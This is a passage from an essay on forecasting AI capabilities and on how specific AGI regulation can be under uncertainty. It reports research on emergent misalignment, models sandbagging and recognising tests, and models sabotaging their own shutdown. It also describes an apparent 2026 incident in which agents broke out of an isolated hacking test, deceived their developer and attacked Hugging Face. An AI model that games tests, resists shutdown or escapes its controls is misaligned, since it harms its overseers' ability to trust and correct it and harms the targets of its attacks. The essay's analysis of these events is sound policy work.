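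But researchers can't tell from a smooth curve what a model will be able to do. In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere listed abilities, such as adding long numbers, that seemed to be missing from smaller models and appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers.

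Their explanation is easiest to see with arithmetic. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. The skill improves steadily, but the score on a test that gives credit only for perfect answers stays near zero and then rises steeply.

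This helps explain the jumps, but forecasters can use it only if they know in advance which small skills to measure. People also often care about whether the whole task succeeds. Someone who asks for a working program, for example, wants to know whether it runs rather than what share of its lines are correct.

Models can also show a new ability without further training. Bengio and colleagues note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A test without that prompt would have missed an ability the models already had. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps in ability are and can't yet tell whether newer forecasting methods will help.

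### Narrow training with broad effects

A model's conduct can also change in ways that surprise its developers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by generating statements that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class.

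*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the new training erodes the safe behaviour that earlier training produced. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't easily account for the security class examples. They also asked the model for insecure code, so simple erosion should have done similar damage.

Later researchers have found the effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained narrowly in medicine, one in finance and one in sports. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside its subject. The medical model misbehaved in 26.8% of its answers, the finance model in 34.5% and the sports model in 27.3%.

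These percentages are less certain than they look, because another AI model usually decides which answers count as misbehaviour. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar themes, 4.52% did. So some of the effect may come from unusual training of any kind. The rates for medicine, finance and sports are several times higher, but they are not directly comparable because the models and judges differed.

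The original result surprised researchers. They now know that this kind of training is risky and can test for the effect, but they can't predict how large it will be. Much of what people know about AI behaviour began as a surprise that others then reproduced.

### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a test with 1,000 questions has a 99.9% chance of finding none. A service that answers a billion questions a day would still give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

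Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast such failures from a small test. A model doesn't always answer a question in the same way, so each question has some probability *p* of producing the bad behaviour, even if the model's first answer is harmless. For most questions *p* is tiny, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest values. Jones and colleagues turn each *p* into a score that rises with it:

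ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the highest scores, they expect a nearly straight-line relationship:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

*S*(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. The researchers fit a line with parameters *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in their test, then extend it. To estimate the score of the worst question among 90,000, they set *S* to 1/90,000 and solve for ψ.

The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

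They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each giving the model a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average.

The results of Jones and colleagues are good evidence that some of an AI system's behaviour can be predicted. But they never forecast beyond a thousand times the size of their test, and they assumed that users would keep asking the same kinds of question, whereas attackers change their methods when one fails. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a long task. The method forecasts the behaviour of a model that already exists, so it can't predict what a new, more capable one will do.

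### Why tests have become less informative

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The tests accurately measured emissions under test conditions, but not how much the cars emitted on the road. Language models can create the same problem without anyone programming them to. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In some experiments, models have also done worse than they could on tests of their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

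Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A safe model always passes the evaluator's test, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe drops to about 2%. But if an unsafe model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass only lowers the chance from 10% to about 9%.

A test result that shows bad behaviour can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues warn that some apparent deception may be role-play, in which the model continues a story the researchers started. They cite a study in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, and a later investigation that traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. These are reasons to repeat a test with clearer instructions rather than dismiss its result.

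Even an honest test result may not predict how a model performs in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet hardly changed their scores on standard tests.

Tests can also become too easy. METR, whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, publishes the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of progress. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes people, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour.

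In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

This ceiling is a limit on what the test can measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and long tasks are expensive to make because skilled people have to spend days completing them. Above the ceiling, METR can tell that a model is very capable but can't reliably say how much more capable it is than the previous one.

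### Four forms that AGI could take

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence by what it can do and left open whether it would be one computer, a network of computers or something else. People who discuss AGI often picture a single agent, a very capable system that a company trains and that has goals and acts on them. In that case, a regulator would have to watch the largest training projects, the company's tests of the finished system, and how the company uses it before release. Bengio and colleagues say that leading companies already have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so a regulator that looked only at public products could miss AGI at first.

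In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead expected general intelligence to arrive as a growing collection of specialised services, such as translation and engineering design. One of these services would develop new ones. AI could take over the tasks that people do in AI research one at a time, so no single machine would have to redesign itself. Drexler thought such services would be fairly easy to test before release, because each has a stable design and a definite purpose.

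In Drexler's world, a regulator would have to track the share of AI research done by AI, which he called a leading indicator of faster progress. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research Claude leads is a rough measure of this kind. The regulator would also have to track who uses the services and how they combine them, since Drexler warned that the services could help malicious people or make a dangerous agent easier to build. AI does now help to build AI, as he pictured, but companies sell general models that translate, program and give advice, so testing a model in one service reveals little about what it might do in another.

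*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), considers "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that nobody designed as a whole. In the paper's example, someone needs a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. Together they can produce the report, though none of them could do so alone. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because a specialist agent is often good enough and costs less than the most capable model.

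Patchwork AGI might not arrive at a clear moment. It could grow gradually as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing work among them. People might be part of it, doing small jobs for a network that sets its own objectives. A regulator would have to watch the connections between agents as well as the agents themselves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into a stable, closely connected core. This would be difficult because the agents might belong to hundreds of companies, none of which would see the whole network.

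AGI could also be a large group of copies of one model. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies can exchange information very quickly and may have fewer conflicts with one another than different systems would. By dividing up the work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, the group might be able to do much more than one copy could.

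Copies also tend to share their faults. If 1,000 unrelated systems each have a 1% chance of mishandling some unusual request, about ten will probably do so. If the 1,000 are identical copies, they may all handle it correctly or all fail. A regulator would have to track how many copies are running, how much computing power they use, whether they can communicate and where each one is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that copies on other machines might keep running after someone shuts down the original.

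These forms can overlap. One company could train a single model, run thousands of copies of it, and sell their work as services to customers whose own agents then join a wider network. The July attack already combined forms, with copies of several models working together.

### When AGI might come

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, all of which they call plausible. They developed the scenarios with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

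| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes unreliable judgements and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its mistakes | Antibiotics, whose discovery slowed after the 1960s |
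| Progress continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people giving general directions | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and learns new skills on the job | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Only the last scenario clearly describes AGI, although the third might meet a looser definition. The first, in which progress stops soon after 2025, now looks less likely because METR's figures rose sharply in the first half of 2026. A stall could still begin later, for instance if investors stopped paying for larger data centres.

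A small change in the assumed rate of progress can move the forecast date for a given AI capability by years. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete software tasks about half an hour long 80% of the time, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued from the end of 2025, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in spring 2028 and month-long tasks (about 160 working hours) in late 2030. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time for the same measure at a little over four months. If the length doubled every four months, the dates would be spring 2027 and autumn 2028. Both calculations assume that the trend holds for tasks much longer than any tested so far, and an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs.

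The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This is one of the year's forecasts of faster progress. Clark knows the technology well, but his company benefits when people expect rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) forecasts much slower progress. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts' overall median date is later than 2050. Part of the gap with Clark comes from the definition. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional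 in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could build its successor long before it met that standard in law, for example.

Recent test scores cast doubt on the slower forecasts of AI progress. In an earlier study by the institute, which Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of the same test, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But success on a test doesn't automatically mean success at a job. Bengio and colleagues note that AI that matched doctors at diagnosis in research settings has often taken another three to five years to enter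 widespread use.

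## How uncertainty limits the detail of a rule

If people can't agree on what form AGI will take, how it will behave or when it will arrive, it seems to follow that advice on regulating it has to stay general. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who writes a specific rule must name its object (whom or what it covers), its trigger (what sets it off), the duty, and a test of compliance.
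2. The right choice of each depends on AGI's form and behaviour.
3. Nobody knows AGI's form and behaviour in advance.
4. So recommendations for regulating AGI must stay broad.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is more or less true by definition, but a rule can be exact in one part and loose in another. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are exact, but a company may need judgement to decide whether a strange event counts as an incident. Legislators who are unsure about one part of a rule can leave that part open and still specify the rest.

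The second premise is true of only some rules. To cap how well an AI system may do at hacking, a legislator has to decide what counts as one system, which is hard if AGI turns out to be a network of agents. But a law that forbids a company to sack an employee for warning the government about a danger doesn't depend on what AGI is like. It applies to an employer once an employee has given a warning, and a labour court can judge compliance without knowing much about AI.

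The third premise is too strong. Researchers can forecast some of the behaviour of existing models, and engineers can check what a system is connected to. Most rules that legislators write now will apply first to models of the next year or two, and people know far more about those than about a system that might arrive in 2040. A rule for the near future doesn't have to fit the distant future if legislators replace it in time.

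Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if a specific rule that turns out to be wrong does more harm than a broad one. A mistaken specific rule can waste money or miss the danger, but companies may find a broad rule easy to ignore. Lawyers have studied this trade-off for decades.

### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, sets the required conduct in advance. A standard, such as an order to drive at a reasonable speed, states an aim and leaves its application to later judgement.

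The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules and standards differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials decide most of what a rule requires once, before anyone acts. With a standard, people who want to obey have to predict what a court will think reasonable, and the court has to decide afterwards. A rule therefore takes more effort to write and less to use, so the choice depends largely on how often the same question will come up.

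Suppose a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard but saves *s* in legal and technical work each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper once it has applied to more than *F*/*s* cases. If *F* is $10 million and *s* is $100,000, that takes 100 cases. A speed limit can apply to 100 drivers within minutes. A rule about frontier AI could also apply to many cases, even though only a handful of companies build frontier models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that companies already update their models almost every week. If every weekly update by five companies counted as a case, there would be 260 a year, and the rule would reach 100 cases in 20 weeks. But officials who have to rewrite the rule every few months pay *F* again each time.

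In 1983, Colin Diver focused more on how well a rule fits its purpose. One of his examples was the American rule that airline pilots had to stop flying at 60. The rule was easy to understand and apply, but it grounded healthy pilots of 61 and let some unfit pilots of 59 keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident would fit the purpose better, but people would argue over individual cases. A long table of ages, medical conditions and hours of experience might also fit better than the age limit, though it would be harder to use.

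A rule is likely to be accurate when future cases resemble the ones its writers had in mind, but a standard is likely to be more accurate when cases vary in ways nobody foresaw, provided that whoever judges them later is well informed. So uncertainty about AGI is a reason to prefer standards.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason to choose a standard over a detailed rule when the harm could be catastrophic. After an ordinary accident, a court that applies a standard can compensate the victims and warn other companies, but after a lasting loss of control over AI there might be no court. A standard can deal with that risk only if an official applies it beforehand, for example by deciding whether a model is safe enough to run. The official then has no accident to learn from, and so loses much of the usual advantage of judging later.

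### A direction of change

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give broader advice than a rule or a standard. They recommend a direction in which to change policy, whatever policy the reader favours now. They call this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move if superintelligence were coming.

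They explain the idea with economic equality. Let *X* be how much weight a person thinks governments should give to equality today, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The function *f*_Y(*X*) gives the weight that person should give to equality in those circumstances. In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount to *X*.

Suppose a libertarian gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10, a socialist gives it 7, and the function *f* adds 2 because machines have taken over most paid work. The libertarian should move to 4 and the socialist to 9. They disagree as much as before, but an adviser can tell both of them to care more about equality without deciding who is right. A more complicated function might also change which kinds of inequality people should worry about.

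The approach works only if *f* has some pattern. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if every ideology needed its own answer, *f* would be just a lookup table. They think there are patterns, for instance that people of most political views should put more weight on avoiding destruction by AI and on preventing a race in which developers neglect safety. Bostrom and colleagues leave out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow, such as telling rivals to put more effort into attacking one another.

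This kind of general direction could help a politician set priorities, but it isn't specific enough for a company to comply with. Bostrom and colleagues say that concrete policies will require further work. Their approach also gives little support to the argument from ignorance about AGI, because they keep their advice general so that people with different values can use it. They are fairly specific about the technology, assuming cheap machines that could do almost all human work and might quickly build better versions of themselves. Someone who knew exactly what AGI would be like could still give this kind of advice.

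### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, do argue from ignorance. They recommend that governments begin with high-level principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. (A principle in their sense is much the same as a standard in Kaplow's.)

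Schuett and colleagues want regulators to closely supervise how companies apply the principles. Regulators would perhaps be based permanently in developers' offices, and they might require a safety case before each deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues think that regulators who don't know enough to write detailed rules could still judge whether a company's own practices are adequate.

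To decide how specific a requirement can be, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. They also ask who should fill in the details. Legislators are usually poorly placed to set details that need frequent changes, because statutes take the longest to update. They then apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023.

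| Practice | How specific a requirement can be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies on when to add safeguards or pause | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | The best methods differ between models and keep changing |
| Reporting information about models | Specific | It is fairly clear what governments need to know |
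| Security | In between | Experts know a lot about security but less about attacks on AI |
| Channels for reporting flaws | Specific for ordinary software, less so for AI | Software companies have done this for years, but flaws in AI can be hard to fix |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on risks | Abstract | Experts disagree about priorities |
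| Preventing misuse | Abstract | Better techniques keep replacing older ones |
| Checking training data | Abstract | Nobody knows all the ways in which data can cause harm |

Even the main advocates of starting with broad principles think that some requirements can already be specific. Their general recommendation rests on seven assumptions: people understand the risks poorly and the risks change quickly; many safety practices are new; developers are best placed to improve those practices; developers' interests differ from the public's; regulators lack expertise and information; regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules; and developers can cope with legal uncertainty. None of these assumptions is about what form AGI will take, so they would justify starting with principles even if everyone agreed on that form.

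The assumption about developers' interests doesn't clearly favour principles. Companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle might need rules, but the same companies might look for loopholes, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests. Schuett and colleagues say they don't know which consideration is stronger.

The later, more specific stage may also never come. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and shifting towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and hadn't prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started with more expertise than the industry. But AI technology may change before anyone settles on good practice. METR's time horizon, for instance, no longer gives reliable figures for the most capable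 models. If tests keep going out of date like this, principles could become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

### What the 2023 survey measured

A year before that proposal, its lead author had surveyed experts on which practices they already supported. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, contacted 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied were asked how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do.

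The experts agreed with almost all of the statements. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. For several statements, 98% agreed, including that companies should assess the risks of a model before deploying it, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. The experts gave these answers in the spring of 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement. They saw this as an advantage, because others could work out the details of the practices that had broad support.

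Some of the answers support their suspicion. On a scale from −2 to 2, the statement that companies should place "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models scored 1.8, but it is hard to oppose restrictions described as appropriate. Specific restrictions had less support. Releasing models in stages scored 1.3. So did keeping powerful models from public download unless the company can show that releasing them is safe. Offering models only through the company's own interface scored 1.2. The survey also asked whether companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People could agree with that whether they would have paused immediately or thought no model would be sufficiently dangerous for 20 years.

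But vague statements didn't always do well. A vague one, that companies should avoid deploying models "much more capable" than existing ones, drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. Registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" scored only 1.1, and the researchers guessed that respondents were unsure which body that would be. Paying outsiders who report flaws, a fairly specific practice, scored 1.5.

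The choice of people and statements probably also affected the results. The researchers mostly invited specialists in AGI safety and governance, and conceded that their list leaned towards people they knew. They also took many of the statements from what companies already did or planned to do, which may be why company employees agreed more than academics. The survey is decent evidence that these experts wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities, but it gives very little evidence of which tests they would have accepted.

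### One duty written three ways

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues describe more and less specific ways to require testing. Legislators who followed their outline might write one of these:

- **A principle.** Developers must use adequate methods to test their AI systems for dangerous capabilities.
- **A process duty.** Before releasing a model, a developer must write a plan for testing its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, have an independent evaluator carry out the plan, and send the results to the regulator.
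- **A technical rule.** Before releasing a model, a developer must give it 200 listed hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and may not release the model if it completes more than 20.

Suppose first that AGI is a single model that one company trains. The technical rule is then the easiest to enforce, because an official only has to count the tasks the model can do. But a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and extra training that testers give it, and the developer's staff usually know best how to get good results from their model. A developer could therefore avoid the rule by testing its model badly. The list of tasks would also soon be out of date.

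The process duty works better, since the evaluator can choose current tests and an official can still check that the plan and the results exist. The principle also covers the model, but the company and the regulator may spend months arguing about what "adequate" means.

Release triggers both the process duty and the technical rule, which leaves a serious gap. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so neither would have applied to it. Legislators could close this gap by making both apply from a model's first internal use. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack, and a company could obey any of the three duties and still cause such an incident. A duty to test therefore also needs a rule about isolating and monitoring the test.

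Now suppose AGI is a network of agents from many companies. A cyberattack might have three stages, and three companies might each sell an agent that can do only one of them. All three agents would pass the technical rule because none can complete a whole task, and all three process reports would truthfully describe a limited system. But the network could carry out the attack, and nobody would have tested the network.

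The principle works hardly any better. Its wording might be broad enough to include a network, but it doesn't assign the testing to any of the three companies, so each can argue that it was someone else's job. Making the duty vaguer doesn't solve this, because the rule applies to the wrong thing. It would be better to give someone else a specific duty, perhaps by requiring companies that run marketplaces for agents to test common combinations. Uncertainty about AGI's form can therefore be a reason to write several specific rules, each for a different form.

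### Why compute thresholds date

A compute threshold is meant to identify dangerous models by the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many.

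Legislators like this measure because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. For most language models, a good estimate is six times the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces of text it trains on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

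A month later the same company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that it made by training V3 further. R1 worked through a problem at length before answering, and on tests of mathematics and programming it came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. The further training took only a small fraction of the computation that V3 had needed, so a model near the frontier was well below both thresholds. Ball points out that many thresholds predate reasoning models and would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier.

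Both laws count further training by the developer towards the total. This doesn't help much if a small amount of further training can improve a model as much as a large amount of the initial training.

Neither law counts the computation that a model uses after training, while it works on a task. Suppose a model solves a hard problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and a program can recognise the right answer. If the model makes *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 10%, 20 attempts raise the chance of success to 88%. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Making 20 attempts takes 20 times as much computation as making one, but adds nothing to the total that either law counts. The more developers rely on methods like this, the less a model's training shows about what it can do.

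Training is also becoming more efficient. Ball puts the improvement at about 400% a year, which would let a developer get the same result a year later with roughly a fifth of the computation. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two years. An equally capable model could fall below California's threshold after one year and the European one after two.

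A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As AI advances, the threshold will eventually include smaller companies whose models are no longer especially capable. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the cutoff value. It mentions the number of users as another possible measure, though that would miss a model that a company uses only internally.

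Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Under his voluntary scheme, private bodies would certify developers, who would in return get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Regulating companies is useful even without that scheme, because it would cover internal models and frequent updates, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. But legislators would still have to define which companies are covered, probably by how much they spend, and a small company might build something dangerous without spending much. Regulating companies one at a time would also do little about a network that no company controls.

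### Specific measures that suit many forms

The main objection to the claim that recommendations must stay broad is that some specific measures would be useful whatever form AGI takes. For example, Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Securing the models themselves may also be useful in every case.

Incident reporting suits almost any form of artificial general intelligence because an event triggers the report. A single model, a thousand copies of it or a network of AI systems can break into a company's computers. The victim may notice before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July, so a good system would collect reports from both.

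Even here, though, legislators can base a rule on too narrow a prediction of what will go wrong. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground, though deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count separately.

Whistleblower protection depends even less on the technology. Employees often notice problems long before officials do. One of OpenAI's teams, for example, had noticed agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack. A law can specify exactly whom employees may tell and which forms of retaliation are banned. The protection would be less useful for a network of agents, because there might be no employee who sees enough of it to know that something is wrong.

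Security matters because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it for a fraction of what it cost to train. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues note that experts have already written fairly prescriptive security guidance, and that national security agencies have relevant knowledge that many companies lack. For instance, a rule could require two people to approve every copy of the weights. This would help if AGI were one company's model or many copies of it, but not if it were a network of models that anyone can download.

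These examples show that not every recommendation has to stay broad. But they don't settle how safe an AGI must be before a company may run it, or how the company could prove that it is safe enough. Uncertainty is still a fairly strong reason to keep rules on those questions broad, because the answers depend on how the system behaves, and nobody has reliable tests for that yet.

### The costs of vagueness

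Vague duties are hard to enforce. Suppose the law had said only that frontier AI systems must be safe and secure, and a prosecutor had accused OpenAI of breaking it in July 2026. OpenAI could have replied that it took a sensible precaution by running the tests on isolated computers, and that the isolation failed in a way nobody expected. The court would have had to decide what a responsible developer would have done, with little settled practice to draw on.

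A duty to run monitoring software during every hacking test would have made the case much simpler. OpenAI says such software would have given early warning of the break-in. Nobody needed to know what form AGI would take to write this rule, although it is easier to think of after the attack.

Vague duties also leave companies unsure what the law requires. A cautious company may spend money on precautions that no regulator wanted, and a reckless one may do very little and hope a court accepts it. Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers can handle the uncertainty because they are few and rich. That is reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but less so for the smaller companies that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover. Officials with wide discretion can also treat companies arbitrarily.

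Finally, a broad law can leave companies to define their own duties. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write policies for handling dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues suggest that legislation could be at least as specific as those promises. But if the law requires only that a company have a policy, the company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them.

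California's law partly works this way. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of its contents. A company that makes few commitments and meets them may therefore face less legal risk than one that fails to meet more ambitious commitments.

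## Whether to act before the evidence is in

A legislature that knows how it would regulate advanced AI still has to decide when. It can act now, while the evidence for the worst harms is indirect, or it can wait and risk acting too late.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

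AI spreads faster than researchers can study it, which is part of the difficulty. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. A careful study of how a model affects its users can take a year or more, and by then many of those users will have moved on to a newer model.

Governments can ease the dilemma by paying for evidence or requiring companies to produce it, so that it arrives sooner. They can also choose measures that are easy to reverse if the danger turns out to be small.

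### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the precautionary principle is the usual guide to acting on incomplete evidence. Governments adopted a well-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that version, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. But it doesn't oblige a government to act, and officials can still weigh the costs.

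In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle, under which the people who propose an activity bear the burden of proof. Applied to AGI, it would require a company to show that its system was safe before building it. Nobody can currently do that for a large language model, so the strong version would amount to a ban.

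The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution carries risks of its own. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a government that blocks nuclear power as a precaution may end up with more coal-fired power stations, whose smoke kills people. A regulator that holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but not from the disease. Officials who applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid both the drug and the delay, so they can't use it to decide what to do. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the danger that comes most easily to mind and forget the others.

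A ban on advanced AI would have risks too. It might slow medical research, leave computer security teams with weaker tools, or move development to countries with looser rules.

Sunstein's objection shows that officials have to compare the risks on each side, but for some measures those risks are plainly unequal. A duty to report incidents, for instance, is unlikely to delay a cure for a disease. Sunstein accepts the weaker version of the principle. He also thinks precaution can make sense against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that officials consider the precaution's costs and whether it could cause a disaster of its own.

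### The case against a high bar of proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that if governments wait for strong evidence before regulating, the evidence may never arrive. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

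Some harms are also easier to study than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, and can check that the training worked. The subtler associations that remain are much harder to measure. Officials who respond only to harms that researchers have measured will neglect those that are difficult to measure.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three very similar quotations with the subjects blanked out and invite the reader to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who argued against action on climate change in 1990. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill.

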